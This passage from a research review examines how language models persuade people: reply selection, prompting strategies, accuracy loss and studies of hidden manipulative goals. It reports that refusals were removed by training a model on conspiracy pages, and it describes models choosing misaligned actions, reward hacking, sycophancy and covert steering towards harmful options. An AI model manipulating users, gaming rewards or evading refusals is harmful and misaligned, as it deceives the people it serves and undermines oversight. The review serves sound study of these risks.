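where "arg max" means the reply for which the prediction is largest. If three candidates had predicted final ratings of 58, 63 and 61, the participant would see the second.

This step doesn't change the persuading model. It works only if the candidate replies differ. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9, so adding more candidates helps much less than making them more varied. The true gain is smaller than the predicted gain because the reward model makes mistakes.

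The table shows the effect of each version relative to the control group, in percentage points. The researchers could not fine-tune most of the commercial models, so they tested only reply selection on those. The commercial figures are from the last study.

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Reply selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
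| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | – | 8.9 | – |
| Grok 3 | 9.1 | – | 9.7 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | – | 11.8 | – |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | – | 12.7 | – |

The headline figure, that post-training made AI up to 51% more persuasive, comes from the small Llama, which improved from 5.9 to 9.0 points through reply selection. The large Llama improved by 28%. The commercial models in both studies gained an average of 0.6 points, or about 6%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from. They also point out that all the candidate replies at each turn came from the same prompt, so a system that could also choose between strategies might gain more.

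Fine-tuning on successful conversations increased persuasion by an average of only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that a conversation can succeed because the participant was easy to persuade, and imitating the AI's side of such a conversation teaches the model little. A reward model can partly account for this because it compares different replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

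With reply selection, a model small enough to run on a laptop was as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with few resources could build persuasive systems this way. However, the judge that picked the small model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the complete system was not small, and some of its persuasiveness may have come from the judge.

Reply selection uses information that is mostly missing from pretraining text, which contains many speeches and sales letters but rarely records how far each one moved its readers. The reward model learned from tens of thousands of cases in which researchers had measured this effect. It could use those measurements only because it already understood English and politics from pretraining. But the extra 2 or 3 points for the Llama models also depended on the measurements, so text had not taught these models everything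 about what persuades people.

### Eight ways of telling a model to persuade

Prompts are an easier way to change a model's behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each AI persuader one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The other seven added a strategy, in most cases one suggested by research on human persuasion. The middle columns of the table show the average difference in persuasive effect across all the studies, in percentage points. The last column shows the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the final study.

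| Prompt | What the model should do | Against the basic prompt | Against the information prompt | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and much evidence | +2.3 | – | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Use any or none of the other strategies | +1.4 | −0.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.3 | −1.0 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 | −2.3 | 12.0 |
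| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative | 0.0 | −2.3 | 6.9 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | – | −2.3 | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's own values | −0.8 | −3.1 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.5 | −3.8 | 2.4 |

The information prompt produced an effect of 10.6 points and the basic prompt 8.3, which gives the 27% figure for prompting. The information prompt came first in three of the four sets of conversations, and the gap between it and the psychological strategies is large. In the first set, which covered only ten issues, the debate prompt did slightly better. Chen and colleagues also later found that an instruction to rely on information nearly halved GPT-5's effect.

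The free-choice prompt described all the strategies, including the best one, and let the model adapt to the person it was talking to. A model with a good practical understanding of persuasion should have done at least as well with this prompt as with the researchers' fixed rule restricting it to facts, but the models did about a point worse. The simulated market showed the same kind of gap between describing a strategy and using it, though the gap here is much smaller, since free choice did beat the basic prompt.

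Stories and moral appeals may still be able to persuade people. The models may have used them badly, or the techniques may suit people better than machines. Storytelling here meant sharing personal experiences, and an AI has none that a listener would find convincing. Deep canvassing was designed for a patient human visitor, and spending the first few turns on questions leaves less of a nine-minute chat for arguments. To check that the models had attempted the requested strategies, the researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 conversations. In each group, the requested strategy received the highest average score. But the researchers did not compare those grades with human ones, and a model can recognisably attempt a technique without doing it well.

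### What the number of claims explains

Prompts that led to more factual claims also tended to be more persuasive. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in effects among all their experimental conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. They got similar results when they replaced the claim count with participants' agreement that they had "learned a lot".

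The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so they can be confident that the information prompt increased persuasion. They can be less confident that the claims caused the increase, because a prompt that asks for facts also changes a conversation's tone, length and structure. In the last study, the norms prompt had an effect 0.9 points lower than the basic prompt's, even though it produced 12 claims per conversation, almost three times as many. Many of those claims were presumably about how many people agree with a policy, which may be a weaker reason to support it than evidence about what the policy does.

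The number of claims doesn't fully explain the gain from reply selection either. For the Llama models, selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, they would account for about 0.35 points, but selection raised persuasion by 2.3 points. The reward model must therefore have selected replies mainly for something else, such as the relevance, clarity or timing of their points. These qualities are closer to what people usually mean by rhetorical skill, and the researchers measured none of them directly.

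The number of claims helps to explain why some AI persuaders do better than others, but it explains much less of why they persuade at all. In the average condition, the AI made 5.6 claims per conversation and moved people by 9.4 points. At 0.30 points each, the claims would account for only about 1.7 of those points. The prompts for moral reframing and deep canvassing produced between one and two and a half claims per conversation, yet still moved people by roughly 7 points, about two-thirds as much as the information prompt.

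Conversations with few checkable claims still contain arguments. For example, "People who depend on a service should have a say in how it runs" is a reason to support a policy, but nobody can look it up. Some of the 7 points probably comes from hearing such reasons, and some may come from politeness towards a friendly chatbot or from a sense of what the researchers want. The study can't separate these effects because no group had a persuasive conversation without arguments.

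### Why the most persuasive AI was less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the AI's messages, and a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted the 81% of claims that scored above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. That sample came only from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how accurate the ratings are for the much denser messages that other models wrote.

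In the last study, asking the models for information made every one of them more persuasive and less accurate. Each cell below shows the average for the other seven prompts, then the figure for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
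| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok 3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

With training, too, greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Reply selection made the Llama models more persuasive but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

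The results mostly count against one possible explanation, that falsehoods persuade because a model can invent evidence to suit its argument. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. This is a weak test, because the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 points. The comparison across conditions in the last study is more informative. Each additional claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, but with the total number of claims held fixed, each inaccurate claim was associated with 0.30 fewer points. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that adding a false claim had almost no effect on persuasion.

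A better explanation is that models make more errors because they make more claims. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made roughly 17 accurate claims and 11 inaccurate ones per conversation, compared with about 7 and 2 under the other prompts. A model prompted to keep supplying evidence presumably gives its most reliable claims first and less reliable ones later. Grok 3 was the most extreme case. It made 35 claims, most of them rated inaccurate, and was less persuasive than GPT-4.5, which made 22.

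The errors can still do harm. A participant who hears 11 false claims may believe and repeat them even if the true ones changed their mind, and in the later experiments with debaters, people hardly noticed when a persuader's claims were false. But the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy isn't inevitable. Among the open models, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without reducing persuasion. Under the information prompt, GPT-4.5 was as persuasive as the newer GPT-4o and noticeably more accurate. The accuracy percentages are also rough. For GPT-4.5 under that prompt, 56% of claims were accurate in one study and 72% in another that began a few weeks later.

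To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive models, prompts and training. They used a statistical model, based on data from other conversations, to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. The measured effect in these conversations averaged 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. They contained 22.5 claims on average, and the checker rated 30% of the claims inaccurate. The combination also included access to personal data, which on its own added only 0.4 points on average.

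The newer models in the later experiments with debaters had an effect of about 13 points. The policies were different, so the figures don't show a decline, but they give no sign that another year of progress in AI made models much more persuasive.

### A small model trained on arguments

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) used a different method to test how training contributes to persuasion, and got partly opposite results. They started with a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they first trained it on web pages that promote conspiracy theories, which overcame the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on claims paired with supporting arguments, from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic.

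The last stage was preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Here, both answers were arguments for the same claim, and the better one was whichever had changed readers' ratings more. Like the reward model, this stage uses people's measured reactions, but it trains the persuading model on them directly, so it doesn't need a separate model to score the arguments.

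The researchers randomly divided 835 Americans into five groups. Everyone read texts on ten divisive issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and rated their agreement before and after each text. On the study's scale, average agreement rose by 0.103 with texts from the conspiracy-trained model and by 0.178 after the further training on arguments. The difference is 0.30 standard deviations, or 7.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. Preference optimisation raised the increase to 0.185, a gain of only 0.03 standard deviations. Texts by GPT-4 increased agreement by 0.055, no more than the 0.056 for neutral texts.

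Fine-tuning helped in Dalmiere and colleagues' study but not in Hackenburg and colleagues', while the reverse was true of training on people's reactions. The models' starting points probably explain much of the difference in the fine-tuning results. Hackenburg's Llama models could already hold a conversation and follow a persuasive prompt. A model just trained on conspiracy websites may have needed the second stage to learn how to write an argument for a given claim. If so, the gain came from teaching the model the task and is not evidence that ordinary chatbots lack persuasive knowledge. Post-training can also change how persuasive a model is without changing its knowledge, by changing which requests it refuses.

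Dalmiere and colleagues built the pairs for preference optimisation from the same dataset they had used for fine-tuning, so the pairs added little new information. They also caution that finding no significant difference doesn't prove there was no difference. Their means and standard deviations imply a 95% interval for the gain of about −0.05 to 0.06, and the upper end equals most of the gain from fine-tuning. The null result is therefore weak evidence about a method like Hackenburg's, which used tens of thousands of conversations and chose among replies at every turn.

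The result for GPT-4 is harder to interpret. On average, its texts did almost exactly as well as the "neutral" ones, even though it had a persuasive prompt and personal details about each reader. A 200-word message by its successor, GPT-4o, had moved Hackenburg's participants by 6 points. The comparison group may explain part of the difference. The neutral texts were single sentences that asserted the position, such as that the penny should stay in circulation, so they may have persuaded people a little themselves. But this can't fully explain the result, because the trained models' texts clearly beat the same sentences. The analysis is also inconsistent. A supplementary calculation puts GPT-4 ahead of the neutral texts by 0.10 to 0.15 at every level of initial agreement it reports, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages. The finding that GPT-4 persuaded nobody shouldn't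 carry much weight until someone repeats it.

The study's design also limited what it could find. The texts were static, so the models could not respond to objections or add evidence on request, and an 8-billion-parameter model has much less knowledge to draw on than a commercial one. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance, which they acknowledge as an oversight. The experiment does establish that further training can substantially change how persuasive a small model is without any change to its pretraining.

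### Knowledge of the world and knowledge of rhetoric

The prompt experiments suggest a more mundane explanation than Hinton's of how models turn text into influence. On this reading, models learn facts about subjects such as housing, hospitals and immigration, and persuade people by telling them things they didn't know. Factual texts such as encyclopaedias would then contribute more to a model's persuasiveness than writing on manipulation such as Machiavelli's.

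Several results support the idea that facts help models persuade. Prompting models to use facts worked better than prompting them to use any psychological technique, and larger models knew more and persuaded more. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), who found that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, as evidence that facts can persuade people even when the facts go against their identity or disposition. Conspiracy theories are a favourable case, though, because they make factual claims that evidence can contradict directly, whereas an opinion about taxation also depends on values.

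The other reading is that knowledge of rhetoric matters but is hard to see in these experiments. The prompts varied which technique a model attempted, not how much it knew about persuasion, so a model with the information prompt still had everything it had learned from speeches and sales manuals. It also used rhetorical skill in following that prompt, because choosing which of a thousand true statements about the health service will matter to a sceptical pensioner is itself such a skill. This reading can also explain results that the number of claims does not: the 7 points from conversations with hardly any checkable facts, most of the gain from reply selection, and the failure of the norms prompt despite its 12 claims. It is also compatible with the tie between coached debaters and an AI slowed to their speed.

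The evidence favours the view that world knowledge explains *differences* between AI persuaders, at least when those differences come from the prompt. It does not show how much of the remaining effect comes from skill and how much any fluent one-sided case would achieve. Researchers could restrict a small model and a large one to the same facts, as in the test suggested for the AI and the debaters. If the large model's advantage disappeared, its extra pretraining had mostly given it more facts. If the advantage remained, the large model must be using the same facts better.

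## Whether knowing manipulation techniques makes a model effective

A model can define guilt-tripping and still be unable to guilt-trip anyone. It can also write a guilt trip that fits the definition but leaves the listener unmoved, or use one on a listener who would have agreed anyway. Hinton's argument requires both that a model can use a technique it has read about and that the technique is what changes the listener's mind. Researchers have tested both steps, but rarely in the same study.

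### From description to behaviour

Much of the text about manipulation describes it without demonstrating it. A history book may report that a courtier flattered the king without quoting the flattery. Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model acts on facts from its training that the prompt doesn't mention. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German.

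A model can also learn about a trait from descriptions but not show it until further training brings it out. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained two small models on 1,000 documents about each of several invented characters, who each had two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their human friends. After training on the documents about Ducky, the models never discouraged friendships. The researchers then trained them on sample answers that showed only the harmless trait, such as the rubber-duck style. Across the characters and models, the other trait then appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, though the sample answers never mentioned it. Models that weren't trained on the documents didn't develop it.

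A prompt could have a similar effect without the extra training. When Hahm and colleagues took a model trained on documents about Ducky and prompted it to explain science like a rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45% of its answers. The effect could also carry across documents about different characters. The researchers added documents about another character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Training in the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, even though no document mentioned both whisky and rubber ducks.

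These results give Hinton some support, because a model that has only read about a manipulative character can start to behave like one. But the documents changed how the models tended to behave and probably didn't give them new abilities. Any fluent model can already write that it might be time to let old friends drift away. Flattering a suspicious king into signing a treaty takes skill, and the experiment didn't test whether the models' advice would have worked on a real person.

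Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of descriptions on a larger scale by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor AI loyal to the model's own goals. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs, at about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%, while adding the same proportion about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. On questions that the added documents didn't cover, the documents about bad behaviour made no difference, but those about good behaviour still helped a great deal.

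The effect of good examples lasted through post-training. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the post-trained model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did slightly better than the ordinary one, so training on more text about bad conduct doesn't reliably produce more of it in the finished model. A choice between two written options also shows only what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, and predicting an action is different from carrying it out.

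Researchers at Anthropic got similar results for behaviour that is a little closer to social influence. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that said Claude often games its instructions to get a high score, but didn't demonstrate the behaviour. In the largest model of one series, the rate of this behaviour rose from 4.7% to 9.1%. In another model, the documents also increased political sycophancy, which means giving users political answers that match their views. Realistic post-training removed almost all of the increase in the most harmful behaviours, such as deception, and reduced the rest. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and they used far more text about a single behaviour than a model would normally see.

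### Stating a rule and applying it

A model may have the right tendency and still apply a technique badly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts and then use them. Some of the concepts were psychological biases that a manipulator might exploit, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which means continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after a correct definition, they failed about 40% of the time to produce a valid example or to edit one as instructed. They also misjudged whether a given example was genuine about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

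The best models in that study, GPT-4o and its contemporaries, are now old. In newer work, the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), models saw the record of a source that always reported the opposite of the truth. Several Qwen models correctly said that the source was lying. When asked in a separate prompt which of two new options would pay, those same models accepted the source's claim more than 80% of the time. The gap was much smaller in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested leading models on cancer treatment decisions. The models mentioned the correct next step but failed to choose it in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap, but it may not have been better at acting on its knowledge, since it committed to decisions more readily than the others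 and was often wrong.

In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which external tools, such as a search engine, they would need for a task, then watched which ones they used. They scored the two separately, with 100 meaning that the tools matched the task exactly. On tasks that needed no tools, GPT-5 scored 94 for saying so and 59 for using none, while GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 24 for saying so and 46 for using none.

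Letting a model reason before it answers sometimes closed the gap between stating what it needed and acting on it. On tasks that required tools, the reasoning version of a large Qwen model scored 97 for acting, up from 57 and level with its score for stating. But on tasks that needed no tools, reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at stating what it needed and worse at acting on it. Since the gap can shrink, grow or reverse from one task to the next, a model's ability to explain manipulation is poor evidence of how well it manipulates, which only tests on people can measure.

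### Predicting who will change their mind

A skilled manipulator should also be able to judge what effect their words will have. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then predicted each participant's second rating from the transcript and the first rating.

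The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and GPT-4o was the best predictor. A correlation of 0.46 means the predictions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people changed. GPT-4o's typical error (the root mean square) was 20 points. Guessing the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the changes. The models predicted how far a particular person would move only slightly better than a constant guess. They were also given the participant's replies, including any signs of agreement, whereas a persuader has to choose each message before seeing the reply to it.

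Shen and colleagues also ran existing systems for detecting manipulation on the same conversations. Eight of the nine scores, which covered things such as truthfulness and manipulative strategy, had no significant relationship with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated weakly with belief change (0.14). This counts against the idea that recognisable tactics drive belief change. However, the main analysis ignored the direction of the change, so it treated a tactic that backfired the same as one that worked.

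Models can be more useful for predicting average effects. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. The simulated effects went in the same direction as the human effects but could differ in size. A campaign could use such simulations to discard messages that would backfire, but they would be less reliable for choosing the best of several effective messages.

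It remains unclear whether the best predictors are also the best persuaders. GPT-4o was both the main persuader and the best predictor in Shen and colleagues' study, but they didn't test whether its predictions helped it persuade. When they repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the persuader, beliefs changed by almost the same amount. Hackenburg and colleagues' reply-selection experiments are better evidence that prediction can help, but the model that made those predictions had learned from people's measured reactions as well as from text.

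### A hidden goal with and without tactics

The most direct test of whether tactics matter is to give two persuaders the same goal and tell only one of them which tactics to use. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 233 people, who discussed hypothetical financial or emotional problems with an AI. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. A neutral AI tried to help, a second secretly tried to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of hidden goal and a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

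In the financial problems, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases when the AI had only the hidden goal, 59.6% when it also had the strategies, and 28.3% when it was neutral. For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The strategies seem to have added nothing, though the study was too small to be sure. Judging from the percentages, each group in the financial part had about 38 people making three decisions each, so the true difference could easily be 10 points in either direction.

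The effect on people's ratings of the options was less clear. Compared with the neutral AI, the hidden goal alone raised ratings of the option the AI promoted by 0.48 standard deviations in the financial problems, and the goal with strategies raised them by 0.68. In the emotional problems, the goal alone raised ratings more (0.56) than the goal with strategies (0.34). A possible drawback of explicit tactics is that people notice them. In the financial problems, 28.9% of participants who met the AI with strategies volunteered that it seemed to have an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who met the AI with the hidden goal alone. Sabour and colleagues hadn't asked about this, so more people may have noticed.

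### Google DeepMind's nine studies

The Google DeepMind studies by Akbulut and colleagues made the same comparison with many more people. They ran one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). In each study, about a third of the participants read one-sided information cards, and the others had a chat of at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. In the other, its instructions were to pursue the goal using named manipulative cues. The researchers looked for eight such cues:

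- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- attacks on an out-group ("othering and maligning")
- doubt about the people and institutions around the participant
- doubt about the participant's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In the policy studies, participants discussed questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a fictitious campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two made-up supplements, and could ask for advice or give up some of their bonus for a trial.

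For people who initially leaned against the side that the model or cards favoured, the researchers counted how many crossed the midpoint of the belief scale. For everyone else, they counted how many moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale. The table gives the share of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the published counts.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to use cues |
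|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: view grew stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: view grew stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
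| Health: view grew stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative cue when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. The most common cues were fear, attacks on an out-group and guilt. But none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions of the model. Both versions did better than the cards on every outcome except donations.

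In finance, the model with only the hidden goal got 27 percentage points more people to change sides than the cards did. Adding the instruction to manipulate increased that advantage by only 3 points. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation helped people understand the technical details of the investments. If so, much of the effect came from explanation, which fits the earlier evidence about facts.

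The health results are the best evidence that manipulation techniques work. When given only a hidden goal, the model did no better than the cards at changing people's preferences, and it was significantly worse at strengthening the preferences they already had. Telling it to use manipulative cues significantly raised the share of people who changed sides, from 41% to 55%. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, so they don't know how often the model used them in health conversations. Participants also rated the model with the manipulative instruction as more knowledgeable about health (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8), while the two versions scored almost the same on policy. The researchers suspect that built-in safeguards made the model repetitive and dull on health topics. The manipulative prompt may have helped mainly by getting it to say more.

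The instruction to use cues may have had a small real effect on beliefs in all three topics. Each of the six belief measures in the table was higher with the instruction, and each involved different people. If the instruction made no difference, all six would be higher by chance only about once in 64 times. However, only the model without the cue instruction was told not to deceive or invent misinformation, so the extra effect might have come from the other model's freedom to make things up. The effect didn't clearly extend to actions, where the two versions never differed by more than about 2.5 percentage points.

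The researchers also found that, in individual policy conversations, attacks on an out-group and doubt about the participant's surroundings were associated with more belief change, and appeals to fear or guilt with less. These correlations are hard to interpret because the model chose when to use each cue. It may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make such appeals look counterproductive even if they helped a little.

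Counting the cues was also difficult. A language model did the counting, and it agreed with experts on about 95% of clear cases. On borderline examples, its accuracy against human labels was only 57%, and both expert and lay reviewers showed little agreement with it. Errors like these can hide a real relationship between a cue and its effect. The comparison between the two versions of the model is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and the result doesn't depend on identifying cues correctly.

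The results varied by country, but they don't show where manipulation works best. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and American samples differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions even though fewer of them strengthened their views. But these tests combined people who talked to the AI with people who read cards. If Indian participants are simply more willing to sign petitions or give up a bonus in a study, the same pattern would appear even if the AI affected people in all three countries equally.

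### Persuasion that nobody asked for

In the experiments above, researchers gave the model a goal. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examines which techniques models use when nobody tells them to persuade. The researchers turned 40 posts from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into opening questions, then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. A language model played the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. Another model labelled the techniques in the replies, using a list of 40.

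Of 7,657 replies, all but three contained at least one technique. The most common was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of replies. Under a definition broad enough to include logical appeal, it would be hard to answer a question helpfully without persuading. The next most common technique was framing, which means presenting information to favour a certain interpretation, at 34.3%.

The comparison with people is more informative. Poungpeth and colleagues labelled 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same posts. Only 22.6% used logical appeal, and they relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony than the models' replies did. Threats appeared only in the human comments. Most language models must have been trained on Reddit text, so if they simply imitated the persuasion in their training data, their replies should have looked more like the comments. Post-training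 is probably why they didn't, since developers reward calm, well-organised answers.

When the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible, the models mostly used more of the techniques they were already using. Logical appeal rose to 77.4%, framing rose by 18 points, and replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21% to 4%. The models' choice of techniques depended much more on the subject of the conversation than on the user's style, which had little effect. Encouragement, for example, appeared in 53% of replies about mental health. A manipulator who exploits individual weaknesses would presumably pay more attention to how someone is talking. But the users were simulated, so the audit can't show whether any of the techniques would change a real person's mind.

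### Whether knowledge of manipulation does the work

If knowledge of manipulation explained why models persuade, telling a model to use that knowledge should make it considerably more persuasive. The instruction made little difference in policy and finance, and no clear difference to people's decisions in the smaller study by Sabour and colleagues. The larger gains in health have other possible explanations. When models aren't told which methods to use, they also seem to rely more on giving reasons than on applying pressure. On this evidence, overt tactics such as guilt and fear contribute little to how persuasive current models are.

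The best reply is that these experiments, like those with political prompts, changed a model's instructions but not its knowledge. In DeepMind's policy studies, the model used manipulative cues in 8.8% of its responses even when it was given only a hidden goal. If those responses were distributed randomly, more than a third of five-turn conversations would have contained at least one. The studies therefore compared some manipulation with a lot of it, and a small amount might be enough to influence people.

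Skilled manipulation may also be hard to count. A good manipulator leaves out an inconvenient fact, or mentions a risk just as the listener is starting to worry about it, and rarely makes an obvious threat or invents a deadline. DeepMind's list doesn't include either of the subtler moves. The suspicions of Sabour and colleagues' participants suggest that explicit instructions push a model towards crude versions of the listed tactics. If so, adding those instructions could hide the value of subtler skill.

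This reply shows that the experiments haven't ruled out an important role for knowledge of people. But it isn't evidence for one, because honest teachers also choose relevant facts at the right moment. To separate knowledge of manipulation from this teaching skill, researchers would have to change a model's training text. Tice and colleagues have shown that this is possible by replacing most discussion of AI in one model's training text with other material. Someone could do the same with writing about manipulation, keep the facts about policy and finance, and compare the model's persuasiveness with that of a model trained on the original text. A model the size of Tice and colleagues' should be large enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues' small Llama model was persuasive. Deciding what to remove would be harder, because most novels include people manipulating each other.

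## Personal information and reading the listener

A persuader has to know something about a listener to choose the facts that will matter to them. Most experiments give the model a profile of the listener, such as their age, education and politics, and test whether adapting its arguments to the profile (personalisation) makes them more persuasive. A few experiments give the model no profile, so it has to find out what the listener knows and wants before choosing what to say, an ability called planning theory of mind. The evidence that profiles help is weaker than is often assumed, and a model that uses profiles well isn't necessarily good at finding out the same information for itself.

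### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 900 Americans on Prolific for short written debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then randomly paired each participant with GPT-4 or another participant and told them which side to argue, regardless of their own views. Participants had four minutes to write an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion.

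The experiment had 12 conditions with 50 debates in each. The conditions varied by whether the opponent was a person or GPT-4, whether the opponent had the six facts, and whether Americans hold weak, moderate or strong opinions on the topic. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to "astutely use this information". Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. For those who argued in favour, the researchers replaced each rating *A* with 6 − *A*, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent.

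The table shows how the odds of agreeing more with the opponent after the debate differed from those in a debate with a person who had no data.

| Opponent | Difference in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the human debaters. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, even its lead (64.2%) was not statistically significant.

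### What 81.2% and 64.4% mean

Salvi and colleagues also report that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. This is equivalent to the 81.2% increase in odds, since 0.644 ÷ 0.356 is about 1.81.

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose 40% of people give a rating of 4 or 5 after debating a person. The odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.667. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 1.208, or a chance of 1.208 ÷ 2.208, which is 54.7%. In this example, GPT-4 would raise the share of people who agree by about 15 percentage points.

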